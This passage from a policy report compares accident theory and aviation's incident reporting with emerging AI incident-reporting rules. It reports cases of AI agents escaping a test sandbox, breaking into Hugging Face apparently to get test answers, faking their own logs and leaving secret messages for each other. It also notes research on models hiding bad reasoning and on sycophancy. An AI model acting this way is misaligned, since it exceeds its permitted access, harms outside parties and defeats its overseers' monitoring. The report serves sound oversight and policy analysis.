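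Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. People set limits on what a system may do, such as "cooling must keep up with the reaction", and they need a way to enforce each limit and feedback on whether it is holding. An accident means that a limit was missing or inadequately enforced. Control may also weaken gradually. At Bhopal, years of cost cutting removed refrigeration, postponed maintenance and reduced staff, until almost any slip could have caused a disaster.

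Leveson also distrusts the phrase "root cause", because an investigator can always go back another step and must choose where to stop. In 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali in Colombia entered "R" into the flight computer when they needed "ROZO", and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. Leveson lists seven explanations, including the crew's haste, the computer's design and the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Each fits the facts, and an investigator who picked only one would miss chances to prevent another crash.

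### What to record

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) points out that an investigator's model of how accidents happen affects the results of the investigation. People's models also affect which facts they record before an investigation, and some of the facts they leave out will be gone by the time an investigator arrives.

| Theory | What to record | In the shop |
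|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | The cause, the event and the harm, as separate entries | A live card was in reach; the agent paid with it; the shop lost 40 dollars |
| Reason | The state of every safeguard, including any that held or went unused, and the conditions behind each hole | Whether the monitoring program was running and the employee had read the log |
| Perrow | What the safeguards have in common, and similar runs that ended well | Both checks depended on one log; how many earlier runs also had an empty log |
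| Leveson | Who set the limits, what they assumed, and what feedback they had | Who allowed live cards in tests, and why they thought it was safe |

The shop can record the event in a minute, and software can record the state of the safeguards on every run. Finding out about decisions takes interviews and reading old emails, which is hard to justify for most near misses but makes sense when the event could have caused serious harm.

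### How far the theory applies to AI

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no system for tracking near misses in AI has been widely adopted, so there is little direct evidence about learning from small failures in AI. Safety engineering's older theories are also difficult to apply to AI for several reasons.

Two copies of an AI model are much more likely than two human employees to make the same mistake, because the copies have the same training. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this as an example of a fault in the system itself, which can cause whole classes of incidents.

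A single report of a fault in an AI model can help every business that uses the model, because the developer may be able to correct the fault for all of them at once. But these businesses are also exposed to the fault at the same time, so the first accident may happen on the same day as the first near miss.

Shared faults also make it hard to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether harm spread over many deployments of one model is one incident or many. A database could sensibly record both the number of distinct faults and the number of times each occurred, because otherwise 400 reports of one fault might look like 400 independent warnings.

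A second copy of the model also makes a poor safeguard. Suppose the agent wrongly pays in 1 run in 10, and the shop uses a second copy to check it. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would miss 1 wrong payment in 20, and both would fail together in 1 run in 200. But if the agent paid because it mistook the live page for a test page, the checker may well make the same mistake. If the checker makes it half the time, both fail together in 1 run in 20.

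A model may behave differently when given the same task again, so an engineer who cannot reproduce a near miss should not assume that the fault has gone. If a fault appears in 1 run in 50 and a repair does nothing, there is a 36 per cent chance that the next 50 runs will all be free of it. The engineer would need 149 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

On the other hand, engineers can repeat an AI near miss far more easily than one at a nuclear plant. The shop could rebuild the page with a dummy card and run the agent 1,000 times to see how often it types in the card number and how often it goes on to pay. That would give the shop its own ratio for one model and one task, which is better than borrowing Heinrich's. The ratio would still be wrong if the rebuilt page differed from the real one in a way that changed the agent's behavior.

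*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) notes that Reason's model emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. But the federal guidance warns that an AI agent may look for a way round an obstacle. If a safeguard fails against 1 attempt in 50, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has about a one in three chance of getting past it. An investigator therefore needs to know how many times the agent tried, as well as whether it succeeded.

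**It may be impossible to find the cause inside the model.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. This case fits Perrow's theory well, because a developer could test every change separately and still miss the effect of combining them.

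An investigator can read an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, but that reasoning may be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the bad behaviour. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought therefore still needs testing.

Reason and Leveson offer a partial solution, since investigators can ask why the safeguards failed without knowing why the model did what it did. But Manuele's question about Heinrich remains open, because nobody can be sure whether a much larger failure would have the same cause as a small one without knowing what causes the small one.

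Researchers have begun to adapt the older methods to these conditions. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's incident into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The approach comes from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an unsafe act back through supervision to the organisation. In the shop, access to a live card would be a contextual factor, and mistaking the live page for a test page would be a cognitive error. Different categories may need different repairs by different people, since the shop can change the agent's access but only the developer can retrain the model.

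Sidhu and colleagues also want companies to preserve organisational records, including assumptions about risk, who approved what, and any design changes after release. Answering Leveson's questions requires records like these, which an agent's log will not contain.

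## How aviation reports and investigates, and how far AI can copy it

People who design reporting systems for AI often start from aviation, which has two main channels. Aircraft operators must report accidents to an independent investigator, and anyone in the industry may report smaller problems in confidence to a body that cannot punish them. The industry would learn slowly from accidents alone, because there are so few. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counts 551 airliner accidents worldwide from 2020 to 2024, about 110 a year, of which about 12 were fatal. By contrast, the confidential channel in the United States received about 408 reports every working day in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

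### Accidents

The international rules for investigating aviation accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own decisions may be among the causes.

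An operator must notify the NTSB at once if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft is substantially damaged, or if a listed serious incident occurs, such as a fire in flight. It must also preserve the wreckage and the flight recorders. Investigators work out what happened, with technical help from the companies involved, and the board decides on the probable cause. The board cannot fine anyone or order changes, so it issues recommendations. US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use the facts investigators collect.

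On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter crew were flying above the permitted altitude, and a search for a culprit might have ended with them. The NTSB asked why they were too high, and found that the army had not made sure its pilots knew how far their altimeters could be wrong. The first cause listed in its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, is the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. Investigators can evidently name organisations and criticise them severely without apportioning legal blame.

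The investigation took a year. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) announced 74 findings and 50 recommendations, but the board depends on others to carry out the recommendations. The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the helicopter route after an urgent recommendation in March 2025. Other recommendations needed action by Congress, which left for its August 2026 recess without agreeing on a final safety bill, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. Some investigations elsewhere take many years to produce a public result, or never produce one. Airways magazine reports that authorities had released final reports on only about 58 per cent of the airline accidents of 2020 to 2024, and on about 41 per cent of the fatal ones.

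### How confidential reporting began

The second channel exists because a warning reached only one airline's pilots. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 85 passengers and seven crew, according to Aviation Safety magazine.

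Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place, at night, and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots discovered their error after landing and reported it to United's new internal programme, which sent a warning to every United pilot. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from about 2002 that argues for confidential reporting, notes that United had no means of passing the warning to other airlines. The TWA crew therefore never heard about the danger.

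The FAA set up a national scheme within five months. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, and although people could tick a box on the form to request anonymity as far as the law allowed, the form also had spaces for their name and signature.

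Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that it soon became obvious that people in aviation had misgivings about a regulator collecting such reports. He directed the system that replaced the FAA's, so his account is not neutral. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports instead. NASA does research and has no power over pilots' licences. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA kept offering a broad waiver until 1979, so the main change was in who received the reports.

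NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports in its first three months (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). Fifty years later, it has received over 2.3 million (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026).

### What happens to a report

A private pilot flying up the Californian coast called the controllers at least four times and got no answer. To stay out of the controlled airspace around Monterey the pilot descended and followed the shoreline, but strayed half a mile into it anyway, for about a minute. No controller got in touch. The pilot's account appears in NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter. A report like this one goes through six steps:

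1. The pilot fills in a form, which takes about half an hour. A strip at the top carries the pilot's name and contact details, and ASRS stamps it with the date.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, but NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA or an airline. If the report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA; if it describes an accident, to the NTSB and the FAA. In both cases the pilot's name stays on it.
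3. If the analysts see a hazard that someone should deal with soon, they send a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to correct it.
4. The analysts combine the report with any others about the same event and decide which reports deserve full analysis. They may telephone the pilot to clear up what happened and why.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else in the report. It sends the strip back as a receipt and keeps no copy, so any questions have to come before this step.
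6. After a final check the report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original. A few reports also appear in the monthly newsletter.

An alert can lead to a quick, cheap fix. In 2023, ASRS warned Los Angeles airport about confusing markings. The airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it nearer the runway so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

Few reports lead to an alert. In June 2026 ASRS received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, about one for every 340 reports. In its first three months it issued 130 alerts, about one for every 11 reports. ASRS cannot make anyone act on its alerts. Billings and colleagues received responses to 108 of the first 130, and action was under way on 70. An earlier edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a response rate of 24 to 36 per cent for the years 1999 to 2006.

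NASA's *Supporting Statement*, filed in September 2025, estimates the volume at about 126,000 reports a year. About 85 per cent come from airlines, which forward reports their staff have already filed in the company's own scheme. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

Analysts are not allowed to check a report by contacting other people, so the database contains what reporters believe happened. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events. If reports of a hazard double, the hazard may have become more common, or another airline may have started forwarding its reports.

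### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA makes two promises. The first, in federal regulations since 1979, is that it will not seek ASRS reports or use them to punish anyone, unless they concern a crime or an accident.

The second concerns violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, for instance from a controller who saw the Monterey flight on radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that it will impose no fine and will not suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

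- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

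The returned strip is the proof. A pilot can file any number of reports, but once the FAA records a violation, the third condition rules out another waiver for five years.

Reynard thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement. The waiver was controversial from the start, and in 1979 the FAA narrowed it. Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. The narrower version evidently did not stop people from reporting, since ASRS now receives about eight times as many reports in a busy month as it did in its whole first quarter. A government considering a similar waiver for AI companies should expect the same controversy.

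### Just culture

The FAA's waiver distinguishes inadvertent violations from deliberate ones. A just culture, in Reason's sense, applies a similar distinction within a workplace. Suppose the engineer at the online shop left a working card in the test set-up because the instructions did not mention cards. The shop should correct the instructions and thank the engineer for speaking up. If the engineer knew the rules forbade live cards and used one anyway to save time, the shop could reasonably discipline the engineer. It should also check whether everyone else was breaking the same rule, because if so, the rule may need to change.

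For *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan (2025) interviewed 15 laboratory workers and five people in aviation. Twelve of the laboratory workers said their organisation had a reporting system but people used it only for serious incidents. They feared blame, stigma and losing their jobs, and some disliked the paperwork or the new rules that followed each report. One worker who was not wearing safety goggles got drops from a burst HIV sample in the eyes, and still hesitated to tell a supervisor for fear of a scolding. The aviation workers said the law required a just culture and that failing to report was itself a breach. Vijayan recruited a small sample from personal contacts, so the numbers are weak evidence, but people in most offices would recognise the reasons for not reporting.

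Rules cannot guarantee this kind of culture, even in aviation. At the board meeting on the Potomac collision, an NTSB official said that FAA air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. The FAA could promise not to punish controllers for reports to NASA, but that would do little to reassure a controller whose own manager discouraged reporting.

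### Finding patterns across reports

A report can show why something went wrong but not how often it happens, so the industry combines reports with data from aircraft. In 1997 airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which includes the FAA and NASA. Higgins describes in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* how the team's members agreed early on not to compete over safety and to share their data openly.

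Flight recorders were once mainly a tool for investigating crashes, but safety analysts now also use their data from ordinary flights. Analysts might notice that aircraft are approaching a certain runway too fast or poorly lined up, before there is an accident. Incident reports may then show why, perhaps because controllers are giving crews too little time to slow down. With both the flight data and the reports, airlines can choose a remedy that deals with the cause.

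Higgins puts the risk of dying as a passenger on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, and gives the team's approach much of the credit. The approach probably deserves some, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over the past 30 years, and we can't observe what would have happened without the team.

The Potomac collision shows how this can fail. Reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners, but the FAA mostly reviewed them one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. Once, an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter. Local controllers formed a working group, which recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The FAA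 already had the warnings, unlike TWA in 1974, which never received United's. The NTSB has since recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where they happen.

An AI reporting office could easily repeat this mistake. If it only checked whether each report showed that a developer had broken the law, it might close 500 reports without noticing that they all described agents getting out through the same kind of test environment.

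### Companies instead of pilots

The waiver works partly because it covers pilots as individuals, and they have licences that the FAA can suspend. ASRS does not take reports from businesses, although airlines may forward what their employees write. In AI, most legal duties to report fall on companies. An engineer at a developer has no licence to protect and is more likely to worry about being fired or sued. A similar scheme for AI could keep that engineer's name secret, but a waiver like the FAA's would be of no use to them.

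Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies, which is a closer model for AI developers. *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics*, an article by the law firm Shackelford, explains that the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme can spare a company enforcement action altogether, while the ASRS waiver only spares an individual the penalty. *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure*, an older article in the trade publication AviationPros, lists the conditions. The company must tell the FAA immediately after finding the violation, and before the FAA finds it. The violation must be inadvertent and must not raise doubts about the company's qualifications. The company must act at once to correct the problem and then develop a comprehensive fix.

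So a company gets more protection than a pilot, but it must admit the fault to the regulator under its own name and repair it. The repair would be the hardest condition to apply to AI, because a developer may only be able to limit a faulty model's access rather than repair the model itself. A regulator would have to decide whether taking away the model's payment card counts as a comprehensive fix. Safe harbours for AI companies also raise other legal questions.

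Railways are a useful test of whether ASRS can be copied in another industry. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways, with a nearly identical form and a contract that also costs about $3 million a year. It expects about 4,000 railway reports a year, or $750 per report. Railway workers are protected through agreements between the regulator and each railway company, whereas pilots don't need their airline's permission to benefit from ASRS. A reporting system for AI would probably be more like the railway one if it protected engineers only when their employer had signed up. A law that protected engineers directly would remove the need for their employer's agreement.

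Some defenders of the comparison want AI to copy aviation's reporting system more closely. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once filed an ASRS report after misunderstanding a garbled radio message and clipping restricted airspace. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Accascina argues that AI companies also need a place to admit failures without each report turning into a lawsuit or a scandal. Accascina's main objection to SAFE, a proposed exchange run by its member organisations, is that the body receiving the reports should be public and non-commercial, like NASA. Accascina would keep the reports confidential and publish the lessons by default, so that developers outside the membership could learn from them.

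### Who else can see what happened

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied to Accascina that aviation has an advantage AI lacks, because controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything. Passengers also notice a violent manoeuvre, and a crash is hard to hide. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the only record may be a log that the developer controls.

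Immunity is worth less to those who are less likely to be caught. Suppose the FAA has a 1 in 5 chance of noticing a stray aircraft, and would suspend the pilot for 30 days. Filing a report takes the pilot half an hour and saves six days of suspension on average, without making the FAA more likely to notice. Now suppose a developer faces a fine of $1 million for an incident that outsiders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering. A waiver is worth $1,000 to the developer, which might not pay for a lawyer to read the report before it is filed.

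Accascina called the objection a very good point and answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. That is true, but it does not explain why a company would report its worst incidents.

People also report events that no radar could show. In June 2026 flight attendants filed 2,022 ASRS reports, and much of their work takes place out of any controller's sight. Reynard found that people confessed to human errors in more than 70 per cent of the reports received by the mid-1990s. Many of them presumably wanted to prevent the next accident, or to tell someone about something that troubled them. An AI engineer might report for the same reasons if the channel is safe.

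Aviation's visibility is also partly the result of regulation. Rules require aircraft to carry flight recorders and transponders, which broadcast their position. Governments could likewise require AI developers to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and to show them to an investigator after a serious incident. They could also make the penalty for concealing an incident much larger than the penalty for the incident itself. In the example above, a $50 million fine for concealment would make the developer's expected loss from staying silent $50,000, even at the same 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery.

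Outsiders also see more of AI than the objection suggests, at least once an agent leaves the developer's systems. Flores points out that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's models on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. A cloud firewall also detected activity by ROME, an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training. The training team at first took this for an ordinary security incident, and traced it to the agent only by comparing the firewall's timestamps with its own training records. Outsiders can often tell that something happened, but they still need the developer's logs to find out what.

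AI incident reporting would work better with reports from more witnesses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Higgins suggests putting a report button in every AI product that would send users' complaints to both the company and a shared safety body. Users can't see an agent's logs, but they can notice problems without them, as the shop's bookkeeper did with the strange payment.

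### Models that keep changing

An aircraft type must pass certification before it carries passengers, and airlines may then fly it for decades with changes that the regulator has approved, so a lesson about its controls stays useful for as long as it flies. AI developers, by contrast, may release a new model every few months and alter existing ones between releases, sometimes without telling users. If an investigation took a year, as the NTSB's did, its findings might concern a model that nobody used any more.

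Defenders of the comparison can reply that most of what aviation learns from reports is not about a particular aircraft. The TWA crash involved a misunderstood clearance and a badly read chart, and either mistake could have happened in any airliner. Lessons about AI may also outlast a particular model if they concern the conditions around it. A live payment card within reach of a test agent is dangerous whichever model the agent runs on, and so is a supposedly sealed test environment that is connected to the internet.

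Aviation has changed too, and NASA describes incident reports as an early warning of problems with new technology. In recent years the FAA has used ASRS data on drones, satellite navigation and interference from 5G networks. The confidential channel is also much faster than an accident investigation, and quick enough even for AI. When a government agency asks what the reports show about an urgent problem, ASRS typically answers within two to ten business days.

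Some lessons will still expire, such as a warning that one version of a model tends to ignore a certain instruction. Analysts can discard those only if they know which system each report describes. An analyst who reads "Boeing 737" in a pilot's report knows roughly what the aircraft can do, but learns far less from the name of a company's chatbot. An AI form should therefore include fields for the model version, the date, the standing instructions and the tools the model could use. Reporters outside the developer often won't know the model version, so the developer would need to publish a dated list of its changes for analysts to work out the version from the report's date.

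## Setting what must be reported

An airline must report a fire in flight even if nobody is hurt, because the rules list it. AI has no agreed list of reportable events, and an event that is an emergency under one definition may not be covered by another. The definitions differ in whether harm must have happened, which harms count, what must have caused the event, and whether events in training, testing or internal use count as well as those in public use.

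### The main definitions

The OECD's definitions are the broadest, but they do not require anyone to report. They define an incident as an event that causes actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly cause it. The harm may result directly or indirectly from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Because the definitions cover development, they include events during training and testing.

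The EU AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. For example, hospital software causes harm indirectly if it misreads a scan and a doctor who trusts it gives the wrong treatment.

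The Act does not define a plain "incident", and the European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidance that the Act does not require companies to report one. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the OECD does define an incident, but as an "event", a word EU digital laws often use for a situation that could lead to an incident. A European lawyer may therefore take the OECD's term to mean something milder than it does.

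Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if the interference is significant and on a large scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions is one example, but one unfair decision by a recruitment system would not qualify. The draft covers systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

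California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
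- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define the term identically. Only deception can require a report before anyone is harmed. Even if someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws unless somebody was hurt.

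The US federal guidance takes the opposite approach and defines a control incident by what the agent did, not by the damage. An uninstructed action can count whether it happens during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects no one outside the company. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so. The guidance is voluntary, and its definition excludes much that others include. For example, if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write convincing emails, there is no control incident, because the chatbot followed instructions. NIST used "incident" more broadly in its report on the May workshop, to include attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse.

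*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents differently for each model. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. One claim might be that the model cannot help a programmer with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in real software. The developer would have to report any event that weakens such a claim. If such a programmer broke into a bank with the model's help, that would be an incident even if they took nothing and told the bank at once.

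Ortega based the proposal on incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents. Those fields have clear criteria for what counts as an incident, and they also include near misses. Under the proposal, however, the developer writes the claims, so a developer that claims little will have little to report. To prevent this, the government would need to set the main claims itself or refuse a case with too few or too weak claims.

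| Definition | Must harm have happened? | What kind of harm? | What cause? | At what stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system | Any |
| OECD hazard | No, but it must be plausible | The same | The same | Any |
| EU serious incident | Yes | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights obligations | An incident or malfunction, directly or indirectly | After release; testing and internal use are in dispute |
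| California critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Death, injury or catastrophic damage | Interference with weights, loss of control, a catastrophic risk, or deception by the model | Any, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| US control incident | No | None needed; the agent breaks the operator's limits or weakens oversight | An agent's uninstructed action | Development, evaluation or use |
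| US control near miss | No | None needed; a control incident was foreseeable or imminent | The same | The same |
| Ortega's proposal | No | None needed; the event weakens a claim about national security | Any | Public use |

### Hugging Face: the easier definitions

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. This was an incident under the OECD's definition because it actually harmed a company that was not involved in the test.

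The attack on Hugging Face was also a control incident. NIST, NSA and CISA give the unauthorised compromise of a third party's information system as an example of what an agent might do in such an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only within the test. The attack was therefore uninstructed.

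Ortega's definition would not cover the intrusion, because it applies only to models in public use. But Ortega accepts that developers could write similar cases for internal use. One of the claims would surely be that the test environment can contain the model. The agents disproved that claim when they reached the internet, so the developer would have had something to report before the agents got into Hugging Face.

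Other laws may apply to an incident that AI laws don't cover. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), a personal data breach under UK and EU data protection law doesn't require a human attacker. A company that an agent breaks into should therefore check its own duties, whatever the developer does.

### Hugging Face under California law

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined that category's three conditions in July and found each uncertain.

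Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that strengthened the evidence of deception. The findings, as summarised by Mission Local, include agents leaving secret messages for each other and faking parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

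The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena think the deception arguably falls outside the exception. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law.

That leaves "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest condition to satisfy. Most improvements in AI models increase the possible consequences of what an agent does, and this intrusion came nowhere near killing 50 people. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could cause damage on that scale. The agents had carried out an unsupervised cyberattack,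 though a much smaller one.

Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the case for a report is stronger now than when Snow spoke. The office does not seem to have changed its position. Its spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but a frontier model attacking another company while faking its logs is not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

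### Hugging Face under EU law

OpenAI did report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office. Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether it had to, for two reasons.

Whether the AI Act required a report of the intrusion depends partly on the stage at which it happened. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank cep, points out that the model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, which suggests that the reporting duty did not apply. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases.

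The exemption has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Nobody planned this as a real-world test, but the agents acted on real systems, so it is unclear whether the exception applies. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". A developer has to decide whether to report an incident before it can know how the Commission will assess it.

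The exemption may matter less here than the argument suggests. OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it described as "pre-release", so Sol had apparently been released. It would be odd if a released model were exempt from the Act because an unreleased one was also involved.

The other reason is the kind of harm. Fischer and Presta write that the definition arguably doesn't cover the intrusion, since it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They add that the Commission's guidelines for developers of general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but those guidelines are not binding. The intrusion could also count as a serious incident if it involved personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but in July it was still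 unclear whether the agents had taken any customer data.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the intrusion was reportable under the Act, although future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support the view that the definition arguably does not cover the intrusion, so their summary is worth checking against the original.

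OpenAI's report doesn't settle the question, because a company may file one as a precaution. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, makes this easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks OpenAI filed as a precaution after its agents took over a German wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published ten days later, states that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident but not the wiki one. OpenAI had also filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say its agents targeted in May. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report fairly narrowly.

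The intrusion was probably reportable if the Commission's guidelines are a fair reading of the Act, but only the EU's courts can settle whether they are. The AI Office is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the same uncertainty about models that escape from a test. Until someone resolves it, developers would be unwise to assume that the testing exemption protects them.

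### The case for a low threshold

In their criticism of the state laws, Arnold and Llerena argue that if companies report only disasters, the government will learn little that it could not have read in the news. They add that the deception category often requires a developer to investigate before it knows whether it must report, although one purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation. The developer has to establish whether its model was deceptive and whether this reveals a greater risk of catastrophe.

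They would instead ask which events are most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These could be unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or failures of safety or security. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed.

The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted show how much useful information a harm threshold can exclude. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, as Hoefer notes, and the applications would almost certainly fall below the thresholds in California and the EU. But every developer running similar tests would want to know that a model might use a real website when a practice page fails.

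GovAI reaches a similar conclusion in its September 2026 brief, and recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Its main evidence is the Hugging Face intrusion, which led to limited, voluntary investigations. These identified concrete lessons for building safer systems, although California had not required the intrusion to be reported. Unless the rules change, the next developer with a similar failure might legally keep it to itself.

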